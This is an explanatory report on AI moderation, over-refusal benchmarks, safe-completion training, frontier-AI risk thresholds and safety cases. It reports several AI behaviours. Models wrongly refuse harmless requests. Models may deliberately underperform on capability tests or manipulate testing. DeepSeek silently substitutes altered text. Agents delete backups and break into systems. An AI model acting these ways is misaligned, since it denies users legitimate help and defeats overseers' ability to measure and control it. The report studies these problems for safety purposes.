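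The AI companies' rules are also much shorter. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) compares Meta's roughly 80 pages of rules for its social networks with just over three pages for its AI. OpenAI's guidelines were little more than 1,000 words long.

### Training, filters and red teams

A written policy has no effect on a model until developers train the model to follow it. They first show it examples of good replies, including refusals of forbidden requests. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, other software scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

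OpenAI's reasoning models also learn the policy itself. The company adds the relevant rules to a request, records how a model reasons about them and replies, and discards unsafe results. It then removes the rules from the requests and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them.

Separate classifiers check users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's moderation filter, for example, scores text for violence, sexual content, self-harm and similar categories. These classifiers have the same trade-off between missed violations and false alarms as those on platforms. A company can adjust a classifier without retraining the chatbot. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, most teams display a reply while it is still being checked, because most replies are fine.

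Before releasing a model, companies hire people to attack it, a practice they call red-teaming. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 this way before OpenAI released it in 2023. When testers get a harmful reply, developers can use it to improve the training or the filters.

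In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that red teams should find out what new things attackers can do with a general-purpose model, so that others can prepare. They think companies are wrong to have red teams test whether such a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They would also give the work to outsiders, since a developer gains nothing by proving that its product is a good hacking tool.

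### What chatbots refuse

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeated the same test for refusals about every two weeks through the summer of 2025. They chose 421 social issues, 401 from the Pew Research Center's list of topics and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these issues and asked each model to repeat every page word for word. They expected few refusals because the text was encyclopedic and already public.

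| System | All pages refused or flagged | Pages on topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

The gap between the two GPT models is hard to interpret. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as a reason, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of the pages. But length may not have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated more than 380 articles that were longer than one it had refused as too long.

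The moderation filter had a different weakness. Of the pages it flagged, 81.5% were flagged for violence, including articles about television police dramas and a passage on the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

Refusals also changed without any announcement. In early September 2025, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages about abortion to refusing two of them (20%), in the week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. GPT-4.1's refusals on the subject rose soon afterwards, so Dai and colleagues sent it some of the pages another 100 times each. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed the regular test. The repeats show that GPT-4.1's refusals were not due to chance. However, there were no such repeats from before September,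 and no evidence links the change to the Texas bill.

Gao and colleagues studied how users experience moderation. They collected 1,123 Reddit discussions about using AI tools for creative work and analysed a random sample of 130, which contained 3,839 comments and covered six tools. Users of all six described the tools blocking plainly malicious requests, such as those for pornography, scams or hate speech. Users of five complained about refusals of harmless requests. One user who asked for a portrait found that the image generator rejected the word "headshot". Users of all six said that the tools ignored the purpose of a request, for instance by treating a battle in a medieval story as real violence.

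Only five of the 14 policies clearly described a way for users to appeal outside the courts, and these appeals were mostly for account restrictions rather than blocked requests. One user reported waiting five months to get an account back. Reddit posts cannot show how common any of this is, because people rarely write about refusals they agree with, and those who obtain material for a scam have good reason not to post about it.

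Researchers measure wrongful refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill" a Python process, that is, stop a computer program. An early test, XSTest, has 250 such requests, and a later one, OR-Bench, has 80,000. In one of XSTest's original trials, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless requests.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research. It also has 15 requests that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Every model receives each of those five times, for a total of:

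15 × 19 × 5 = 1,425 replies

The extra requests are needed because a model that never refused anything would have no wrongful refusals. The paper's subtitle therefore warns that the refusal rate "misranks" models.

A model's measured refusal rate also depends on what each study counts as a refusal. For the 15 control requests, *RefusalBench* searches the first 600 characters of a reply for strong refusal phrases, so it could miss a reply that starts politely and then leaves out the substance. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human raters count such a reply as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation.

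### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

For some questions, neither a full answer nor a refusal is a good response. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a party, doing homework or building a bomb. Researchers call such a request dual-use. OpenAI's older model o3 gave full technical details in response to one such question but refused a more suspicious-sounding one that asked for the same information.

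*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5 to assess replies by what they would enable. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative. It can answer a question about how car thieves work with an overview of well-known methods, but it refuses someone who states an intention to blow up a building, even if the information requested is harmless.

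During reinforcement learning, each reply gets two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

As an invented example, suppose that full instructions for a dangerous procedure score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Each gets a combined score of 0.1. A general explanation that refers the user to a licensed professional might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a combined score of 0.6. The example shows why the training favours partial answers over full instructions or bare refusals.

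Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's records by comparing two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made replies to dual-use requests safer, while safety on harmless and malicious requests stayed about the same. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a reply that adds safety advice gets a higher one. The improvement on dual-use requests is the stronger result, although OpenAI graded its own models against its own policy.

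Dai and colleagues object that a partial answer can hide that anything is missing. When they asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced a different one that called the island an "inalienable part of China". Their refusal rates do not include such replies. OpenAI's published example avoids this problem because GPT-5 first tells the user what it will not provide, so the user knows to look elsewhere for the rest.

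### What AI companies gained

Platforms had long dealt with people who adapted to every new rule, and had learned to watch how accounts behave as well as what they post. A private conversation with a chatbot has no reshares to track, but the company can still look for patterns across a user's requests or between accounts.

Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws on years of trust-and-safety work at companies including TikTok. She notes that platforms took years to set up a shared database of terrorist material, and wants AI companies to start sharing what they learn earlier than platforms did. She also wants specialists in child development or mental health to help design products from the start, because adding safety later costs more and works less well.

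Platforms also had experience making large numbers of decisions under disputed rules. ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for images connected with the 2024 American election campaign, too many for anyone to discuss one by one. People have the same disagreements about what a ban on "disinformation" should cover whether a person or a model wrote the text. Carozza and Nossel recommend international human rights law as a guide, and want users to be able to object to a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are recommending something close to their own institution, but Gao and colleagues' finding that appeals are scarce supports their recommendation.

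In 2024 Willner told an audience at Harvard that content moderation "doesn't work very well", because moderators are badly paid, poorly trained and often traumatised, and the software misses irony and context. He proposed using language models instead. In OpenAI's own 2023 comparison, GPT-4 moderated content about as well as lightly trained people but worse than experienced moderators.

### A thousand attempts

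A filter that misses one spam message in 1,000 is good enough, since a little spam does little damage. Suppose that a chatbot's safeguards fail just as rarely when someone asks for help with a biological weapon. The probability that they hold through 1,000 independent attempts is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

That leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. If a single successful attempt could lead to a catastrophe, the filter's average performance offers little reassurance. Cutting the chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require about 300,000 representative attempts without a failure, by the 3/n rule from aviation.

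Defenders of filters can reply that the company can see repeated attempts. If it stops a person after 10 of them, the chance of a success falls to about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also think misuse is much easier to identify afterwards, from an account's whole history, than by judging each request as it arrives. This doesn't work for a model that people can download and run themselves, because the developer sees no requests and has no account to close.

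Adding a second filter also helps. If it misses one harmful request in 100, independently of the first, both miss only one in 100,000. But filters that learned from similar examples will tend to miss the same requests, just as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail on the same inputs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts of an attack were obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Their argument holds for a single harmful reply, but a model that can solve problems at each of those stages is more dangerous than one that repeats a web page. OpenAI's 2025 policy therefore counts troubleshooting among the kinds of help that can make a reply unsafe.

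### Harm outside the text

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that even a filter that never misjudged text would miss some misuse, because the harmful part can be outside the text. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The model never sees the malicious web page or file, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences have to be elsewhere, such as in software that scans incoming mail. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

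A reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call model training useless. They differ mainly on how much training can achieve, and the phishing example is strong evidence that it can achieve very little against some kinds of misuse.

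One remedy is to give the model the missing context, but users can lie about it, and even true context can make a model refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that mentioning legal authority could have this effect on small models, and cites a similar result for authorised cybersecurity work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who users are and giving verified ones access to specialised knowledge. This check would happen outside the conversation, but the paper leaves open how to do it.

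Harm can also build up over weeks without any single message breaking a rule. A lonely teenager may come to depend on a chatbot that is always affectionate and available. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A company can monitor whole conversations, but it then has to decide how much attachment is too much, which a list of banned content does not define.

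A text filter is even less effective when the model acts as an agent, using other software to carry out a task. An agent can delete a company's only backup without writing anything offensive, and in the 2026 incidents agents broke into other organisations' systems. The remedies for such harms are closer to engineering. They include limiting what the agent can access and requiring a person's approval before it acts.

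### Companion chatbots and the Digital Services Act

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented personalities. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after forming an intense attachment to one of them. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat them as protected speech at that stage and let claims about the product's design proceed. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes this as a ruling that the output was a product, which is broader than what the judge decided. The case settled in early 2026, before any higher court had ruled on it.

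Other families have sued too, including the parents of a 16-year-old who brought a case against OpenAI in August 2025. Platform law does not fit such suits well, because Section 230 covers what users post. Here the service generated the words, and legal experts largely agree that the protection does not extend to them. Assessing the claim about design also differs from moderation. A moderator would look for the message that broke a rule, while a product engineer would ask whether a child should have had an affectionate chatbot with no time limit. Character.AI changed its product's design in November 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

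Platform regulators have a similar difficulty. In 2024 Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, said that the law covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share the output with others. A private conversation with a companion chatbot may involve neither, so the law may not cover it.

The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for very large online platforms and search engines. A platform stores and spreads what its users supply, and a search engine looks through websites to answer a query. ChatGPT mostly writes new text for one reader, which fits neither description, but it can also search the web. OpenAI reported that this search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the Act's threshold of 45 million. In October 2025, Tech Policy Press reported that the EU was weighing whether to regulate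 ChatGPT under the Act.

The effect of such a decision depends on which part of ChatGPT it covers. If it covers only search, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of answers drawn from the web, but perhaps not those of a long private conversation about suicide. If it covers the whole service, the yearly risk assessment will have to consider how the product's design affects users, including those who come to depend on it.

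## Risk thresholds: from reactor limits to AI capability levels, 2023 to 2026

Refusals and filters make a chatbot harder to misuse. Since 2023 the largest AI companies have also written documents called safety frameworks, which address how capable a model may become before its developer has to take further precautions. These frameworks focus on catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control, and mostly leave insults and bad advice to the companies' other policies.

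### Name a capability, test for it, add safeguards

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and matched each to a set of safeguards, which the company called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks.

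Each developer's policy follows much the same procedure. The developer first names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer then tests new models for that ability, for instance by setting them laboratory problems or comparing what people can do with and without their help. It adds safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if the tests cannot rule that out. Anthropic's safeguards for the weapons threshold include filters, exemptions for vetted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

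### A target with a number in it

Engineers who protect a chemical plant also match the safeguard to the danger, but they start from a tolerable risk. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades such systems by safety integrity level (SIL), which depends on how likely the system is to fail when something calls on it. Khlaaf and Myers West give the ranges as percentages, which amount to these odds:

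| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose that the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every five years, and that the tank bursts unless an automatic valve opens. If the regulator tolerates one burst in 20,000 years, the valve system has to cut the risk by a factor of:

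20,000/5 = 4,000

That calls for SIL 3, and the system may fail no more than once in 4,000 demands. Under the 3/n rule from aviation, showing this through testing alone would take 12,000 representative demands without a failure. So engineers also use failure data on the parts and, as with aircraft software, set rules for how carefully developers must work.

| Step | Safety system at a plant | AI safety framework |
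|---|---|---|
| Describe the danger | An event, and how often it would happen without protection | An ability that could contribute to a catastrophe |
| Set the limit | A tolerable frequency of accidents | A level of ability |
| Choose the safeguard | A system with a maximum failure probability | A list of measures, or an argument that the measures are enough |
| Check it | Tests, failure data and a review of the development work | Tests of the model and attempts to defeat its safeguards |

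The AI frameworks have no equivalent to the reactor figure of one burst in 20,000 years. A capability threshold marks the point at which a developer must add safeguards, but it does not specify how much risk may remain afterwards.

### The same ability at a thousand times the risk

Two hypothetical models reach the same capability level, and each raises a criminal's chance of shutting down a hospital's computers by two percentage points. The developer of the first sells it only to vetted companies and filters its replies, while the developer of the second lets anyone download it and remove the filters.

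| | Would-be attackers with access | Share who get past the safeguards | Added chance of success | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers, filtered replies | 20 | 5% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Free download | 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 20 |

One model causes an extra attack every 50 years and the other causes 20 a year. If thieves copied the first model's weights and posted them online, it would become as dangerous as the second, although its capability test scores would not change. If the hospitals kept better backups, so that either model added only 0.2 points to an attacker's chances, the second model would cause two extra attacks a year instead of 20.

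In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that capability thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk. These thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible, and often leave out who is likely to attempt it and what obstacles they would face.

### Working backwards from a tolerable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. A risk threshold would limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, it might forbid a release that adds more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A third kind of threshold, based on the computing power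 used in training, would only identify models that need a closer look. The EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ operations.

The connection between the other two is a risk model, which traces the paths from an ability to a harm. Suppose a regulator tolerates one extra hospital attack per decade, or 0.1 a year, from a public chatbot that 1,000 would-be attackers can reach. With no safeguards, the model from the earlier example would cause 1,000 × 2% = 20 attacks a year. The safeguards must therefore cut the risk by a factor of:

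20/0.1 = 200

That is SIL 2 under IEC 61508, and the filters may let through no more than one attacker in 200. If the best available filters let through one in 20, 50 attackers will get help, and the model may add no more than 0.2 percentage points (0.1/50) to each attacker's chance of success. The developer would set the capability threshold at that level. A more capable model would need better filters or fewer users.

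Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. Harm from a cyberattack and from a biological attack can both be measured in deaths or dollars, so a company can avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. Companies that leave out likelihood can also set a capability threshold stricter than the danger warrants.

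The main disadvantage of risk thresholds is that risk estimates for AI are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate experts about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no single person controls the overall estimate.

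Someone would still have to choose the number, and other industries share no single figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The range of risks a limit covers matters as much as its level. For American rocket launches, the regulator used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. A company that split its AI risks into enough categories could meet a limit on each and still impose a large overall risk.

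AI adds to some existing dangers, and the same percentage increase can mean very different numbers of deaths depending on the baseline. As Koessler and colleagues point out, 5% more heart attack deaths would be a much greater loss than 5% more shark attack deaths. Limits should therefore refer to the number of extra deaths rather than the percentage increase.

### Estimates so far, and what stands in their way

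Methods for calculating such risks have improved since 2024. Ziosi and colleagues describe one from Malcolm Murray, a co-author of their review, and others, published in 2025. Analysts choose a typical attack, divide it into steps, and estimate how often each step succeeds without AI. They then use a model's test results to estimate how much it helps with each step, and combine the answers. In an invented case, a criminal has to break into a network, spread through it and extract a ransom:

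without AI: 10% × 50% × 20% = 1%

with AI: 20% × 60% × 25% = 3%

In the example, the model adds two percentage points. If each of the three figures with AI were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of eight. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Another group adapted hazard analysis from the aerospace and nuclear industries, and a third estimated how far AI lowers an attacker's costs. Ziosi and colleagues still call the practice "nascent" compared with other dangerous industries, and find little guidance on how test results should be used in a risk model.

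Early reactor analysts had no meltdowns to count, but they had failure records for pumps and valves. AI analysts also lack accident records, and they have few comparable records for the steps in an AI-assisted attack, so they rely on expert judgement and test scores. Test scores can understate a model's abilities, because testers often give it less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than a determined user would. Knowledge of the risk is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable.

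Attackers also adapt. Criminals look for whatever a filter misses and tell one another about it, whereas a pump does not break because its back-up is out of order. A failure rate that was correct in last month's test may therefore be wrong today. The model may adapt too. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

A general-purpose model has no fixed use. Regulators count accidents per reactor-year or per flight hour because a reactor or an airliner does much the same job every day. One AI model may write poems, control a web browser and advise a chemist within the same minute. Koessler and colleagues suggest estimating AI risk over 12 months, which fits company planning, but note that this would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. An estimate for one product with known users avoids much of this problem, though it gives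 little information about the risks from the model's other uses.

### A decision for the public

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers have made the problem worse by changing what safety terms mean, which they call "safety revisionism". AI companies often use "safety" for a model's alignment or for limits on its capabilities, neither of which shows how a product will fail in a particular setting. "Red-teaming" has also lost the meaning it had in computer security, where it tests whether an organisation notices and responds to a staged attack.

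Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation authorities give type certificates to particular designs, never to "vehicles" in general. They therefore doubt that a model's scores on general puzzles or tasks can justify using it to choose military targets or run infrastructure. They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people.

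Their second criticism is that AI companies have the power to decide whether to accept a risk, whereas Chauncey Starr, who proposed early reactor limits, wanted technologists only to estimate it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies justify having this power by citing an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence, and that the result is faster military use of AI under weaker standards. They want new public bodies, with representatives of civil society, legislatures and the judiciary, to decide how many deaths are tolerable and in which uses.

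The charge of weakened standards is most persuasive in defence, their main subject, where a vaguer test could replace existing engineering standards. It is less persuasive for public chatbots, which had no such standards to weaken. They also say that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation, but an appointed commission chose the 0.1% in the reactor safety goals, and British officials working with rough assumptions set aviation's limit of one in a billion. The commissioners and officials, however, worked for public authorities that did not sell reactors or aircraft.

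Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, while AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. Koessler and colleagues view the frameworks much more favorably, but they also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set a risk threshold. They add that a company that releases a model without a threshold has still implicitly accepted some level of risk.

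### Anthropic rewrites its policy

The developers' best reply is that one company cannot control the risk from the whole industry. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot promise to follow the second list if its competitors do not. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

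Its thresholds had also become hard to measure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model had not reached the level at which AI can automate AI research, but that ruling this out now required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Later versions define the threshold more precisely. In version 3.4, of July 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. For example, if a model's effective scale used to grow ninefold in a year, it would now grow 81-fold, because two years' growth would fit into one.

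Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. The chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the company argues mainly that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models (marginal risk), the board and a separate trust must also approve the report. Outside review is required only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits important information, or when the trust asks for it.

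The argument from marginal risk can justify a steady increase in danger. If each new model may be 10% riskier than its best rival, then after 10 such releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as high, though no company took a large step. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this effect, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. Anthropic has promised to say when a model's risk is high in absolute terms, which addresses part of the problem. It has also promised that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it either can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead, but this promise does not apply when a rival is close behind.

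In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The collective problem is real, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023. It also strengthens the case for outside rules, since under such rules an airline cannot skip an inspection just because its competitors do. Anthropic largely accepts this. It writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge whether each relevant developer's safety arguments are adequate, and that this could take the form of national regulation.

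### Critics who expect a catastrophe

Another group of critics thinks the frameworks take the largest dangers too lightly. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks, most from early 2025. They believe that building artificial superintelligence with present knowledge would most likely end in disaster. None of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept once its safeguards were in place, or described a process for estimating the probability of the risks.

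Much of Collman and colleagues' criticism concerns dangers that tests miss. A test shows only the minimum a model can do. A better-equipped user may get more out of the model, and a capable model might deliberately do badly, so a result below the threshold does not prove that the model is below it. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the chance that they failed to think of a dangerous ability, failed to detect one or could not contain it. At the time, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that ignorance is a reason to assume more uncertainty, and that only an estimate showing that the risk is small would justify leaving it out.

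They see extinction as the main danger, while Khlaaf and Myers West see it as a speculative claim that helps companies avoid ordinary engineering standards. Both object that companies impose a risk without saying how large a risk they consider acceptable, though the two sides agree on almost nothing else. Because they start from opposite views of AI's future, the objection is hard to dismiss as a by-product of either view.

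The case for requiring numbers is weaker when they would be guesses about unknown dangers. Collman and colleagues think even a guess is useful because outsiders can see and criticize it. That is a good reason to publish estimates, but it does little to justify letting a company proceed because its own estimate falls below a threshold. The American nuclear regulator was similarly reluctant to make risk calculations a licensing requirement.

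### Critical models and the European code

OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days after the announcement, it began releasing the model to selected organisations. Only a small group of testers has access to the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

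A reactor over its limit would have to shut down, but a model at OpenAI's highest level may go on sale if the company judges the safeguards to be sufficient. That can be reasonable, since access and filters change the risk greatly, as they did for the two invented models. But "Critical" describes only what Astra can do. To judge how dangerous the release was, an outsider would need to know how often the safeguards fail and how many people are trying to defeat them.

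The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk for each danger and explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable. They must define the tiers by capability and may add estimates of risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code also requires monitoring after release and, under certain conditions, independent outside assessors.

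The Act therefore turned a company practice into something close to a legal duty, and GovAI also traces California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly to the companies' frameworks. In American reactor policy, by contrast, a public agency set the goals for the industry. The European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, with fines, in August 2026. It can reject a company's explanation of why a risk is acceptable, but the code contains no figure to compare that explanation with.

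## Safety cases: from British reactors to frontier AI, 1965 to 2026

For about 60 years, British regulators have asked companies that run dangerous plants for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The operator writes the safety case and the regulator decides whether it is convincing. If the regulator instead writes detailed rules, an operator can comply with all of them and still have an accident that the regulator never thought of.

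### From reactors to oil platforms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Owners of the most dangerous chemical sites had to write similar reports from 1984, a decade after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people. Offshore oil companies had no such duty until after a disaster in the North Sea.

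On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha platform removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The permit for that job was kept apart from the pump's paperwork. When a second pump failed that night, the crew started the first one, not knowing its valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded. Two other platforms kept pumping oil and gas into connected pipelines, which fed the fire, and 167 men died.

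Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha shortly before the disaster without noticing how badly the permit system worked. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that checking platforms against detailed rules was not enough, and that operators should have to show they had found and controlled their major hazards. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992, and operators then needed the Health and Safety Executive to accept their safety cases. British waters have had no platform disaster on that scale since. This is only weak evidence for safety cases, because such disasters are rare and the industry also improved its shutdown valves, permits and emergency training after 1988.

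### The parts of a case

A small safety case for the invented hospital's booking chatbot might look like this.

| Part | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Claim | The booking service leaves about one urgent patient a year waiting too long, which the hospital and its patients' representatives have agreed to tolerate |
| Context | One hospital, 200 urgent patients a year, a nurse who checks the queue every day |
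| Argument | The chatbot puts few urgent patients in the routine queue, and the nurse finds most of those |
| Evidence | The chatbot misplaced 200 of 4,000 recorded urgent cases; the nurse missed 10 of 100 errors that auditors planted |
| Doubt | The nurse may trust the chatbot more as the months pass, and check less carefully |

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, and it can apply to any part of the case. If three patients waited too long last year, the claim is false. If the recorded cases came only from patients who described their symptoms clearly, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The doubt about the nurse applies to the argument, which depends on her check being independent of the chatbot.

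The hospital can answer a doubt with new evidence, such as a second audit after six months. It can also narrow the claim or change the service, for instance by switching the chatbot off on days when no nurse is at work. In this way, the hospital can improve the system while writing the safety case.

Safety cases can run to many volumes, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most common method, Goal Structuring Notation, puts the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

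### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when escaped fuel touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer (BAE Systems) and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with an independent adviser.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss and reported in 2009. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as documenting this. When BAE Systems finished its part, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% had no classification. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. He warned against "paper safety", in which documents replace thinking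 about hazards, and proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start from what could go wrong.

Nancy Leveson, who invented STPA, took the criticism further in 2011. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and will tend to overlook evidence that it is not. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little research on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

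Defenders replied that the Nimrod safety case was a bad example of a sound method. Anyone who approves a dangerous system relies on some argument, and an unwritten argument is harder to criticise. They also recommended using independent reviewers and recording defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), which partly meets what Leveson wanted. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, and nobody has properly answered her point about the lack of research.

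### Safety cases reach AI

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed a framework for AI safety cases. A developer would describe the system and its setting, list the outcomes it must not cause, and argue that each is unlikely. The framework focused on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It described four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it safe. As models become more capable, the first kind of argument becomes harder to make, and developers have to rely on the others.

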